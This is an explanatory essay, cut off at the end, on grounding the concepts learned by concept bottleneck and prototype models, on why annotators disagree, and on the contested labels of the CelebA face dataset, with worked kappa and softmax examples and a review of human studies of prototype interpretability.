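# Grounding Learned Concepts in Examples When the Labels Are Contested

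## Three ways a learned concept can be right or wrong

A learned concept is a property that a machine-learning model has learned to detect and that people already have a name for, such as smiling, grey hair, a bone spur or a rude remark. What the model detects depends on the examples it learned from, and it may not be what the name suggests.

An annotator, someone hired to mark up pictures, looks at a photograph of a face from a large training collection and ticks two boxes, "wearing eyeglasses" and "attractive". Each tick is a label, the value that an annotator or a dataset gives an item for a named property. A model trained on the collection later gives both labels to a new photograph. To check whether it learned "wearing eyeglasses" correctly, we can look for glasses on the new face and then test whether the model responded to them rather than to grey hair or a bookshelf. For "attractive",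 the same check can only establish that the model applies the label much as the annotators did. Looking more closely at the photograph can't settle whether other annotators would have ticked the box, or whether anyone should sort faces by this word for the purpose at hand.

### From labelled examples to named concepts

A model usually learns a concept from many labelled examples. It receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, combines these numbers through many layers of adjustable weights, and outputs a score, say between 0 and 1, for "wearing eyeglasses". A formula called a loss function measures the gap between the score and the annotator's label, and training changes the weights slightly to shrink that gap. The procedure doesn't specify lenses or frames, so the model can use any pattern of pixels that predicts the label. If most of the people with glasses in the collection are also old,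 the score will depend partly on wrinkles.

An ordinary image model has no named steps between the pixels and its final answer. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older design that does. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts, then makes its final prediction from those concepts alone. One function *g* turns the input *x* into concept scores, and a second function *f* turns the scores into an answer, so the prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)). One of the paper's models scored knee X-rays on ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and used the scores to grade the severity of arthritis. Another scored 112 attributes of a bird, such as wing colour and beak shape, and used them to choose among 200 species. The design is attractive because a person can correct the concept scores and so change the final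 prediction. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can change that one score, and the grade changes with it. When Koh and colleagues simulated corrections of this sort, accuracy rose substantially.

All of this assumes that the score named "bone spur" tracks bone spurs. Koh and colleagues estimated this by concept accuracy, the share of new examples on which the predicted concept matches the label. Their models were wrong only about 3% of the time on the bird images. They acknowledged in a footnote that a model can reach high concept accuracy through spurious correlations if the set of test images is skewed.

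In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) drew heat maps of the pixels that most influenced each concept score. The maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg. They acknowledged that heat maps can be unreliable, but they also ran a second test. They built X-ray models that estimated a single concept and predicted an arthritis grade from that estimate, training both halves of each model together. They then compared these models with a predictor that received the concept's true value. The predictor's typical error in the grade ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept, while the bottleneck models' ranged from 0.44 to 0.50. Since the models' concept scores predicted the grade better than the true values did, the scores must have carried information besides the concept.

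One response to this is grounding, which means tying a learned concept to examples, or parts of examples, that a person can inspect. Some designs use prototypes, which are stored image parts that the model treats as standard evidence for a concept. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such design. Others tie each concept to a region of the picture. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases where this might help. An earlier model correctly reported a lamp's shade and a cat's leg, but its strongest evidence lay on the lamp's stem and on the background behind the cat. The paper's own method uses outlines that people have drawn around the relevant parts. Training blurs the outlined part, then other parts of the same image, and rewards the model when blurring the outlined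 part lowers its score more. On six datasets, this method scored 8.6 to 42.2 percentage points higher than the best earlier method on a measure of whether the evidence lies in the right place.

### Match, agreement and warrant

Grounding helps most directly with the first of three questions about a learned concept, which is **model-label match**. A concept has model-label match if the model applies it as the training labels do and bases that decision on the evidence it displays. The definition needs both conditions because the cat's leg met only the first.

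Whether a learned concept matches its labels depends on which set of labels is used, as the bird photographs show. The original annotators recorded what they saw in each picture. Koh and colleagues found these records noisy and replaced them with a majority vote by species, so if more than half the crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow got that label. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the two sets in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* and found that they agree on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. A model that recognises the species can therefore get every voted label right without detecting any of the attributes, and still contradict what an annotator saw in roughly one case out of five. Even when Saralajew and colleagues confined models to small patches of the image, the models used the bird's head as a stand-in for its body,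 wing and tail.

**Agreement** is whether different people, or the same person twice, give the same label to the same item. It is a fact about people and doesn't depend on a model. **Warrant** is whether there is good reason, or proper authority, to apply the label that way for a particular use. The use matters even for mundane labels. An optician has reason to leave sunglasses out of "wearing eyeglasses" in a catalogue, while a passport office has reason to count them.

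Any one of the three can hold while the other two fail. Suppose a fashion blogger, working alone, labels ten thousand faces as attractive or not, and a model learns to reproduce her labels by responding to the same jawlines and haircuts she does. Her readers disagree widely about the same faces. A bank then buys the model to help it sort loan applicants. The model matches the blogger's judgments very well, but there is almost no agreement on the labels, and the bank should not use them to sort applicants.

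Suppose that ten annotators label faces as "trustworthy" and that all ten apply the label whenever the person smiles. They agree almost perfectly. But a smile in one photograph is no reason to believe that someone repays debts, so a lender would have no warrant for relying on the labels. The smiling people in the collection were also mostly outdoors, and the model has learned to detect daylight rather than smiles.

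Labels can be warranted even when people disagree about them and the model has learned something else. A chemical laboratory, for example, might need the label "wearing safety glasses". The safety officer, who is responsible for the rule, handles every pair and labels each photograph by whether the pair meets the standard. Other people labeling the same photographs disagree with one another, because the approved glasses look like ordinary ones from the front. The model has learned to detect lab coats. The officer's labels are still the right ones for the laboratory to use.

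In real cases, the three depend on one another. When radiologists agree about a bone spur, their agreement is one reason to trust the label, because they are trained and because surgery or a later scan can prove them wrong. Ten strangers who agree about which faces are trustworthy have no comparable check on their judgment.

### Why annotators disagree

Low agreement has several causes, which call for different treatment. The simplest is a slip, such as when an annotator is tired, clicks the wrong box, or skims for keywords. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, uses "error" only for such slips, not for the variation that remains when people give their best judgement.

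Vague instructions are a second cause of disagreement. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Berlin decided". One careful annotator marks "Berlin" as a place and another marks it as an organisation, because the instructions don't cover city names that stand for governments. Even simple questions can have this problem. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which annotators differed over whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird, although Plank gives "Does this image contain a bird?" as an example of a question people agree on. In other cases, the item lacks information the annotator needs. Whether a message containing a reclaimed slur is hateful depends on who wrote it, and the annotator may have only the text.

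The stated purpose of a label can also change the labels people give. In an experiment described by Fleisig and colleagues, Balagopalan and colleagues asked some annotators for descriptive labels (whether a feature is present) and others for normative labels (whether something breaks a rule). People were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited. If the instructions don't state the purpose, annotators decide for themselves what it is.

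A third cause of disagreement is a difference in taste or experience. Two attentive people with the same clear instructions may find different faces attractive. Or one of them may belong to the community that a comment is about and know how its members use a phrase. In that case, as Fleisig and colleagues point out, the majority may be wrong.

The last cause is a dispute about the concept itself. One annotator thinks attractiveness depends on the proportions of a face. Another thinks it depends on how a person moves and talks, so nobody should tick this box for a still photograph. They may have the same taste, and they agree about everything the photograph shows, but each thinks the other is misapplying the word. A concept is contested when competent users disagree about how to apply it properly, for reasons that more facts about the case do not settle. (The philosopher W. B. Gallie's "essentially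 contested concepts" are a narrower class.) People who differ in taste can accept each other's labels as honest reports, but the two sides of a dispute about the concept cannot both be satisfied.

Better data can remove all or most of the first two causes. Collecting several labels for each item will expose slips, and adding a rule about cities or pictures of birds will fix the vague instruction. When tastes differ, more data describes the spread more precisely but doesn't narrow it. One can replace "attractive" with "60% of these annotators found this face attractive", which nobody needs to dispute, but that is a different label. No amount of data will resolve a dispute about the concept.

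Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, are somewhat more hopeful. They reviewed 132 publications, interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects, and sorted annotation problems by source and remedy. For labels that depend on an annotator's values or beliefs, they suggest the same remedy as for ambiguity, which is to improve the instructions or refine the categories. This would raise agreement, because annotators would follow the instructions even if they disagreed with them. But if the instructions define "attractive" by facial proportions, whoever wrote them has decided the dispute over what counts as attractive, and whether that person had good reason or authority to decide it is a question of warrant.

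Researchers can tell some of these causes apart fairly easily by giving the same items to the same person some weeks later. Someone who slips will tend to contradict herself, unlike someone with a settled taste or conviction. Unfortunately, researchers rarely do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count by Abercrombie and colleagues, which found that 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported such a test.

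### Reliability, validity and kappa

Repeating a test on the same person checks its reliability, which the social sciences pair with validity. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, quote a short gloss that sums up reliability as "can it be repeated?" and validity as "is it right?" Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, illustrates reliability with two thermometers, a mercury one whose readings vary by 0.1°C and an infrared one whose readings vary by 0.4°C. The mercury thermometer is more reliable, but if its scale has slipped by two degrees, its readings will be consistently wrong.

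Jacobs and Wallach illustrate this with people's heights. If you measure someone many times with a ruler, the small errors cancel and the average approaches the true height. If you average heights from dating websites instead, the result is too high however many you collect, because both men and women add to their height, men more often and by more. Similarly, collecting more labels cancels random errors but not errors that the annotators share.

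The standard measures of agreement are measures of reliability. Raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators coincide, is misleading because two people who ticked boxes at random would coincide fairly often. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement one would expect by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Suppose two annotators, Ann and Ben, label 100 faces:

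| | Ben: attractive | Ben: not attractive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: attractive** | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| **Ann: not attractive** | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Ann and Ben agree on 45 + 35 = 80 faces, so *P*ₒ = 0.80. Ann ticks the box for 60% of the faces and Ben for 50%. If their choices were unrelated, both would tick it for 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of the faces and both would leave it blank for 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so *P*ₑ = 0.50. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, which means their agreement is 60% of the way from chance to perfect. Harvey and colleagues note that there is no settled answer to whether 0.60 is good enough.

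Correcting for chance matters most when a label is rare. If two annotators each tick a box for one face in ten, they will agree on 82 faces in a hundred by chance alone, nearly always because both left the box blank. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports four sets of political texts in which under 14% of the labels were positive. Human coders agreed more than 85% of the time on these sets, yet a chance-corrected score closely related to kappa stayed below 0.45. A dataset's builders can therefore report a high percentage of agreement on a label even when their annotators seldom agree on which examples are positive.

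A high reliability score does not establish that raters are measuring the intended concept. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compares two panels of human raters who scored the same items. Each panel was consistent, with reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet an automated judge appeared strongly validated against one panel and uncorrelated with the other. The comparison covers a single dataset and does not show which panel, if either, was right.

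Validity is close to warrant but not identical to it. The two overlap when validity is defined as broadly as Jacobs and Wallach define it, to include even the social consequences of using a measurement. But Jacobs and Wallach also distinguish two kinds of disagreement. People who share an understanding of a concept may disagree about how best to measure it, while people who understand it differently are having what the paper calls "debates about values", even when the disagreement is expressed mathematically. Warrant mostly concerns the second kind of disagreement and who is entitled to settle it.

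### Contested and socially constructed labels

A label can be socially constructed without being contested. A label is socially constructed if its category exists, or has its boundaries, because of social practices. "Ten-pound note" is a clear example. Without banks, laws and a habit of accepting paper as money, there would be only printed slips. Yet people hardly ever dispute which slips are ten-pound notes, and an expert can resolve a suspected forgery by examining it.

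The label "alive" on a picture of a virus is the reverse case, contested but not constructed. Two biologists can agree on everything a virus does, including that it copies itself only inside a cell and has no metabolism of its own, and still disagree about whether it is alive. More facts about the virus will not settle the question. But human customs did not create living things, and the features at issue existed before anyone had a word for them. The example is imperfect because scientists do choose where to draw some of their lines, but the contrast with banknotes is still clear. Many labels that cause trouble in practice, such as "professional" dress, are both constructed and contested.

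### Concept alignment

Getting a model to mean by a word what people mean by it is now a research aim in its own right. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that it has to come before the more familiar aim of giving AI systems human values. They compare the problem to that of a young child who believes that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. An adult and this child will have trouble agreeing on a fair share of juice because they disagree about which glass holds more, even if they value fairness equally. An image model that has attached the word "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures has a similar problem.

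Rane and colleagues' standard is what one could reasonably expect another person to understand by a word. Two people's understandings need not match exactly. If one hears "apple" and thinks of a sweet red one, and the other thinks of a tart green one, they can still shop for each other because both have held and eaten apples. Rane and colleagues concede that this shared grounding is often not enough for complex concepts such as love and democracy, but they consider it a good start even there because it lets people discuss their differences and reach a clearer understanding.

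That seems right, and the proposal works for "wearing eyeglasses" much as it does for apples. But people understand "attractive" in more than one way, so a model that moves closer to one group's use of the word may move away from another's. Discussion may narrow the gap or only make it clearer. Either way, whoever builds the model has to pick a group or an understanding to align it with. Jacobs and Wallach ask people who measure a contested concept to state which understanding they are measuring, and the same demand applies to anyone who tries to align one.

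## A face classifier that shows the examples behind its concepts

A builder who has decided what "blond hair" should mean still has to check whether the model learned that meaning. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, she can see that "blond hair" scored 0.9 for a face, but not what in the picture produced the score. Colamonaco and colleagues' Prototype-Grounded Concept Model replaces the network that produces such scores with a comparison to stored pictures. It labels a face "blond hair" when the hair in the photograph resembles a stored picture of hair linked to that concept, and anyone can look at the stored picture.

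### From a photograph to a verdict

The face photographs come from CelebA, a large public collection of celebrity pictures with labels for 40 attributes of each face. The version that Colamonaco and colleagues used also outlines the parts of each face. Their model goes from photograph to answer in four steps.

First, a segmentation network, which is trained to outline things, divides the photograph into parts, which for faces are skin, hair, lips and nose. The model blacks out everything else before it examines a part, so its decision about a nose can't depend on the hair or the background. The designers gave each part only the concepts that could be seen there.

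Next, the model compares each part with its prototypes. An encoder network turns part *i* into a list of numbers, *zᵢ*, and each prototype *j* has a list of its own, *eⱼ*. A similarity score, sim(*zᵢ*, *eⱼ*), measures how well the two lists match. (For faces, the score multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results.) A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

*q*(*j* | *xᵢ*) = exp(sim(*zᵢ*, *eⱼ*)) / Σₖ exp(sim(*zᵢ*, *eₖ*))

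The denominator sums over all the prototypes, so the probabilities add up to 1. If a nose scores 4, 3 and 1 against three prototypes, their probabilities are 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035.

In the third step, the part gets its concepts from the prototypes. Each prototype has a probability for each concept, and the model averages these probabilities, weighted by each prototype's softmax share. Suppose the three nose prototypes have probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 for "pointy nose". The average is 0.705 × 0.9 + 0.260 × 0.1 + 0.035 × 0.8, or about 0.69. Because this is above 0.5, the model records only a yes. A yes or no has much less room for the kind of extra information that Margeloiu and colleagues detected in other bottleneck models than a finely graded score does.

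Finally, a second network uses the yes-or-no concepts from all the parts to predict whatever the user wanted to know about the whole picture.

Training adjusts the encoder, the prototypes and the other networks to make this sum as large as possible:

log *p*(*y* | *c*) + Σᵢ E[log *p*(*cᵢ* | *sᵢ*) + log *p*(*xᵢ* | *sᵢ*)] − Σᵢ KL(*q*(*sᵢ* | *xᵢ*) ‖ *p*(*sᵢ*))

Here *y* is the task label, *c* stands for the concept labels, *sᵢ* is the prototype chosen for part *i*, and E averages over the softmax probabilities. The term with *y* rewards a correct final answer. The term log *p*(*cᵢ* | *sᵢ*) rewards choosing prototypes whose concepts fit the annotators' labels, and log *p*(*xᵢ* | *sᵢ*) rewards choosing prototypes whose pictures are close to the part, pixel by pixel. The KL penalty grows as the softmax departs from an even spread over the prototypes, which keeps the model from settling on a few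 of them too early.

Because the labels help train the encoder, similarity in this model depends only partly on how things look. Two noses can be close together because annotators called both pointy. This is harmless and probably useful for hair colour, but when people dispute a label, the annotators' habits are built into the measure of similarity before anyone inspects a prototype.

### The concept alignment table

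After training, Colamonaco and colleagues list the prototypes in a "concept alignment table". Each row contains a prototype's picture and the concepts the model attaches to it. In the CelebA table, one row pairs a piece of hair with "bangs, blond hair, wavy hair", and another pairs a patch of facial skin with "heavy makeup, no beard, pale skin". An inspector checks whether each picture really shows the listed concepts.

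One can also start from a concept and collect all the prototypes that carry it. For Colamonaco and colleagues, this collection is the concept's meaning, and they compare it to the way the logician Alfred Tarski defined meaning by matching symbols to the things they stand for. If only two prototypes, with pictures *x*₁ and *x*₂, carry the concept "red", then

"red" is active ⇔ (some part looks like *x*₁) or (some part looks like *x*₂)

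The double arrow means "if and only if". The prototypes for "brown hair" show different hairstyles, so an inspector can infer that the model ignores the style. With an ordinary bottleneck model, the inspector would have no comparable way to learn this.

Two precautions make the pictures worth inspecting. Each prototype starts as a list of numbers, from which a decoder network draws a picture. The list could contain information missing from the picture, so the model encodes the picture again and uses only the result. The pictures also may not resemble any real nose or hair, so halfway through training the designers replace each prototype with the most similar part of a real training photograph and keep that picture fixed from then on. An inspector can judge whether a photographed nose is pointy much more easily than whether a decoder's blurry blend of many noses is.

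The "if and only if" rule simplifies the calculation behind it. Suppose the softmax gives 0.4 to a prototype that is almost certainly "pointy nose" and 0.3 each to two that almost certainly aren't. The average is below a half, so the model classifies the nose as not pointy, even though it most resembles the pointy prototype. The rule and the calculation agree when one prototype gets nearly all the probability, as in the paper's illustrative example.

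The rule also refers to a part being "similar enough" to a prototype, but the softmax has no such threshold. It divides a total of 1 among the prototypes however poor the matches are. If a woman in the photograph holds a flower in front of her nose and the segmentation network outlines the flower, the model will assign the flower the concepts of the noses it most resembles. An inspector couldn't see this problem in the table, because it contains only the prototypes and not what the model will match to them.

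The picture in each row is a real training example, but the concepts beside it are a network's output and may differ from what an annotator ticked for that photograph. The output is the right thing to show, because the inspector wants to know which concepts the model detects in the picture. But a strange row can arise either because the annotators labelled such pictures strangely or because the model failed to learn their labels.

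### Accuracy on faces, digits and birds

Requiring a model to base every concept on a limited set of pictures could make it less accurate. The table below compares the prototype model with a standard concept bottleneck model on three collections. The digits collection contains pairs of coloured handwritten numerals, where the concepts are the two digits and the task is to predict their sum. The birds collection contains the 200 species that Koh and colleagues used.

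| Images | Prototypes | Concept accuracy, prototype model | Concept accuracy, standard model | Task accuracy, prototype model | Task accuracy, standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces | 120 | 78.5% | 81.3% | 83.0% | 84.0% |
| Coloured digits | 30 | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Birds | 350 | 90.0% | 89.9% | 63.4% | 63.6% |

The loss is small on faces and close to zero elsewhere. Concept accuracy is balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on faces that have an attribute and faces that lack it, so random guessing would score 50%. Against that baseline, 78.5% is respectable but not high. All these figures measure agreement with each collection's own labels, so any unreliable labels in CelebA make its figures less reliable too.

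More prototypes would probably narrow the gap, since accuracy rose with the number of prototypes on a fourth collection, of simple computer-drawn objects. But Colamonaco and colleagues acknowledge that each added row makes the table harder for a person to read. A careful inspector could get through 120 rows in an afternoon. For the birds, the model also treats the whole picture as a single part, so an inspector who sees "black wing" beside a photograph of a whole crow can't tell from the row whether the wing mattered.

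### Repairing mislabelled digits

A person who finds a bad row in the table can delete the prototype, change its concepts or add a new picture, and each change affects every later photograph that resembles the prototype. In a standard bottleneck model, a correction applies to one photograph at a time.

Colamonaco and colleagues tested such repairs on the coloured digits. They spoiled the training labels on purpose, relabelling 3s as 1s and 4s as 8s with a probability of 30%, and left the test labels clean. Some of the resulting prototypes paired a picture of one digit with the name of another. Before any repair, the model identified about 93% of the test digits correctly. Deleting the bad prototypes raised this from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their concepts raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. A model trained on clean labels reached 99.2%, so deletion recovered a little under two-thirds of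 the loss and relabelling nearly four-fifths. (Results varied by about a percentage point between training runs, which is too much to say that relabelling is the better method.)

This is a success because the table exposed mistakes in the labels. A model that matched those labels perfectly would have repeated every mistake.

Nothing in the model marks a mislabelled row as wrong. A row that shows a 4 and lists "digit 8" has the same form as a row that shows an 8 and lists "digit 8". The editor can tell them apart because she learned to read numbers as a child, and because everyone else who did so would give the same answer. The clean test labels then confirm that she was right. The experiment thus shows that a person who already knows how a concept applies can transfer that knowledge to the model by changing a few rows instead of relabelling thousands of images.

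The same editor might then review the CelebA table and find a row that shows a nose and lists "pointy nose". If she thinks the nose is ordinary, she will delete the concept, though a second editor might restore it. To find out whether her edit was an improvement, the designers would measure accuracy again on test faces whose labels come from the same source as the training labels. If the annotators tended to call such noses pointy, her edit will lower the score. The score can't show whether she removed an error or introduced one, because this time there is no clean set of labels to compare against.

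Colamonaco and colleagues warn that someone could use the same controls to deliberately steer a model towards a bias. An editor could also introduce a bias unintentionally by acting on her own taste.

### Verdicts without prototypes

On CelebA, the model predicts three attributes of the whole face: "Young", "Attractive" and "Male". These are the labels people are most likely to object to, but the table has no prototypes for them. It has prototypes for the concepts used to predict them, such as "pointy nose", "big lips" and "heavy makeup".

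How the model gets from the concepts to its verdict is also hidden. Some bottleneck models make their final prediction with a simple weighted sum, so a reader can see how much each concept counted. This one uses another multi-layer neural network instead. A man whose photograph the model has classed as not attractive can look up the nose that his nose resembled and the hair that his hair resembled, and he may agree that both comparisons are fair. But he can't find out whether his nose counted against him, let alone why a nose should.

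He could try changing a concept to see whether the verdict changes, as a radiologist can with a bone spur. But on CelebA, Colamonaco and colleagues found that replacing predicted concepts with the labelled ones improved the verdicts only slightly, both in their model and in the others they tested. The labelled concepts may leave out much of what led annotators to tick "attractive", or the annotators may not have been consistent enough for any list of features to predict their choices. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

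The mathematics would allow a designer to move "attractive" into the table. The segmentation network would keep the whole face as one part, and the rows would show faces that the model treats as standard cases of attractiveness. This would be more transparent than the current design, and an inspector might learn a lot from it, such as that all the faces were under thirty. But her instructions are to check whether the listed concept is present in the picture, which presupposes an answer to the question in dispute. Two inspectors could also agree that a face is a good example but disagree about why.

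### Tying a concept to a place on the face

Yan and colleagues grounded concepts in another way. Their Evidence-Aligned Concept Bottleneck Model stores no example pictures. It divides the photograph into a grid of 16 by 16 squares, scores every square for every concept, and takes the average:

*z*_c = (1/256) Σₚ (*w*_c · *F*(*p*) + *b*_c)

Here *F*(*p*) is the encoder's description of square *p*, and *w*_c and *b*_c are numbers that the model learns for concept *c*. Because the concept's score is the average of the squares' scores, a map of those scores shows what each square contributed to it. Margeloiu and colleagues' heat maps instead estimated such influences after the fact.

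Three additions to the training make the model score the right squares highly. One teaches it to match the features inside a human-drawn outline with the correct concept, so that a mouth goes with "wearing lipstick" and not with "eyeglasses". Another rewards positive scores inside the outline and penalises them outside. A square over the lips might still contain information from elsewhere, because modern encoders mix information from across the picture. The third addition, the blurring exercise, is meant to make the score depend on the outlined part itself.

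The model's gain over earlier methods was smallest on faces and largest on birds. On CelebA faces, it found the right place for 99.9% of the concepts tested, against 91.3% for the runner-up. On birds, whose annotated parts are often tiny, it reached 98.4%, against 56.2%. The test is lenient because it draws a square window covering about a sixth of the picture around the strongest evidence and, on faces, counts a hit if the window touches the outlined region at all. The model still scored higher on small regions, where this leniency helps less. When the region took up under 1% of the image, the model scored 83.8%, while three leading competing methods scored between 38.8% and 52.1%.

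A good part of this success comes from training on the same kind of outlines used in the test. The results after Yan and colleagues removed the three additions are more informative. The share of correctly located concepts fell by 35 to 81 percentage points, but accuracy in predicting the concepts hardly changed, so a builder who checked only concept accuracy would have missed the drop. The runner-up on CelebA had the opposite problem, since it usually located the concepts correctly but predicted them poorly.

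Yan and colleagues also ran their tests on the prototype model, after fitting it with a different encoder. On CelebA, its strongest evidence was in the right place for 73.0% of concepts, compared with 85.9% for a standard bottleneck model. But in 92.1% of cases, erasing the relevant part of the face lowered the concept's score more than erasing another part did. The same was true in every case for their own model, and in 53.8% of cases, not much better than chance, for a well-known bottleneck design without grounding. The erasure test is better evidence that a concept depends on its region because it changes the picture directly, and by that test both kinds of grounding work.

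Yan and colleagues' CelebA task has 96 classes, each a combination of eight attributes such as smiling, arched eyebrows, attractive and male. They removed the contested attributes "attractive" and "male" from the list of concepts for experimental convenience, which left 38. Their only stated reason is that they follow the task in an earlier paper. That paper, *Concept Embedding Models* (2022), chose the eight attributes whose yes and no labels were most evenly balanced, then withheld two of them to test how a model performs when its concepts are not sufficient for the task.

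As a result, the classifier has to predict "attractive" and "male" from a weighted sum of the remaining concepts, including lipstick and heavy makeup. A reader can at least see how much lipstick contributed to each prediction. Neither prediction has a region of its own, just as neither has prototypes in the other model.

"Young" stayed in the list of concepts but received no outline, because it describes the whole face. The same is true of "bald" and "blurry." The method can require the model to base its lipstick prediction on the lips, but it can't tie youth to one region, because youth shows in the skin, the hair and the shape of the jaw. "Attractive" would be even harder to train this way, because someone would have to outline the part of the face that makes it attractive. Yan and colleagues caution that the CelebA attributes reflect the judgments of annotators and the biases of the collection,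 and they use the attributes only to test whether a model relies on the right part of the image.

### How well people read prototypes

Neither paper tested its model with human inspectors. Colamonaco and colleagues ask whether people can verify concepts by examining the table, and answer with sample rows in which, they write, "the concepts can be clearly recognized". Yan and colleagues use only automatic measures. Other researchers have tested related models with people, with mixed results.

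*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known early test. It used nearly 1,000 participants to compare two kinds of heat map and two prototype models, mostly on bird species that few people can tell apart. When participants judged a single prediction together with its explanation, they found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they saw four predictions with explanations and had to pick the correct one, they succeeded about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Both figures cover heat maps as well as prototypes. Participants also often disagreed with the prototype models about which image parts were similar.

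*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticised this design for asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale, which it said produces unreliable answers, and for hiding the similarity scores that the models use in reaching a decision. The complaint about ratings gives some reason to doubt the finding on similarity. It doesn't apply to the four-way choice, where participants rated nothing, but hiding the scores may have made that task harder than necessary.

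Designers have mostly responded by building new models. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, surveyed 53 papers on models that use parts of images as prototypes, and 45 of them proposed methods. A single patch doesn't show whether the model is responding to its colour, shape or texture, so some designers now show several patches for each prototype, and one model handles colour separately. Others let people delete prototypes that match the background. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) goes further and lets users split a prototype. If a user thinks that its patches show two different things, she sorts them into two groups, the method makes a new prototype from each, and she judges whether these are more consistent than the original. Because the user makes the judgements at every stage, two users with different ideas of what belongs together would end up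 with different prototypes. Elhadri and colleagues, two of whom later co-designed one of the models below, call the mismatch between human and machine similarity unresolved.

Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test in *DisParQ*. They showed 120 people patches that illustrated one of a model's prototypes, then asked which of four marked regions in a new picture the prototype corresponded to. People chose the region the model had matched 69% of the time for the researchers' own model, and 60% and 52% of the time for two older ones. Guessing would have scored 25% or less. So people can learn something from prototypes about what a model will respond to, and the newer design helps. But they still chose wrongly about three times in ten with the best model, even though the prototypes were of wheels, beaks and other parts of ordinary objects. Participants also gave all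 three models low ratings for the consistency of their prototypes on the most varied collection of images.

These prototypes had no names, so participants had to guess what the model had grouped together. Someone inspecting a concept alignment table instead sees a picture with a list of words beside it. The words could make the task easier, but they could also lead her to find a pointy nose because the row lists one, just as Kim and colleagues' participants accepted explanations for wrong answers.

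Prototypes have also helped people notice when a system is about to fail. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two groups of 25 people judged a program that drives a simulated racing car. In unfamiliar situations where the program failed, the group that had seen prototypes of its decisions rated its safety more realistically, while the other group overestimated it. The groups were small and the method's designers ran the study, but no participant would dispute that a car had left the track.

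Experts seem to benefit less, or at least less evenly. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone. It fell to 15.7 days when they could see a model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they could also see the prototypes behind it. With so few participants, the last improvement could easily be due to chance. Some clinicians did worse with the prototypes than without them, and nothing known about them beforehand predicted who would. Their confidence rose slightly but reliably. If inspectors of a concept table respond in the same way, some will become more confident about a concept without judging it any better.

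An inspector also has to act on what she notices. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 people in total, using bottleneck models without prototypes. In one, participants classified sparrows using concepts such as "striped chest". In the other, they sorted honest emails from fraudulent ones using concepts such as "time pressure" and "operational tone". Some participants could correct the concepts. They changed 33% of the wrong concepts for the birds and only 22% for the emails, and about a third of them never changed anything. For the birds, participants classified more accurately when they had made a correction (88% against 79%), but for the emails there was no difference.

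Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts should be as objective and as easy to identify as possible. Their experiments don't quite establish this, because the tasks differed in more than the clarity of the concepts. Most people have read thousands of emails, so participants may have trusted their own judgment over the model's, while few people can tell a Le Conte's sparrow from a Savannah sparrow.

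Participants also changed 5% of the bird concepts and 9% of the email concepts that matched the dataset's labels. Bogani and colleagues had checked the bird labels by hand against each photograph, so anyone who changed a correct concept was either mistaken or curious to see what would happen. They had no equally good way to check whether an email has an "operational tone". Some of the people who changed that concept may have read the email carefully and disagreed with the annotator, and the researchers would have counted them as wrong.

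## Attractive faces and pointy noses: the CelebA labels

An editor who removes "pointy nose" from a row of the prototype model's table is overruling someone who applied that label to a photograph years earlier. Her decision should depend partly on who that person was, what instructions they had, and whether a colleague would have applied the same label, but very little of this information is public.

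*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014) introduced CelebA, a dataset for training programs that describe faces. The dataset contains 202,599 photographs of about ten thousand celebrities, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, for a total of about eight million labels. The paper says only that the labels came from "a professional labeling company". It doesn't name the company, publish the instructions, or report how many people labelled each picture or how often they agreed.

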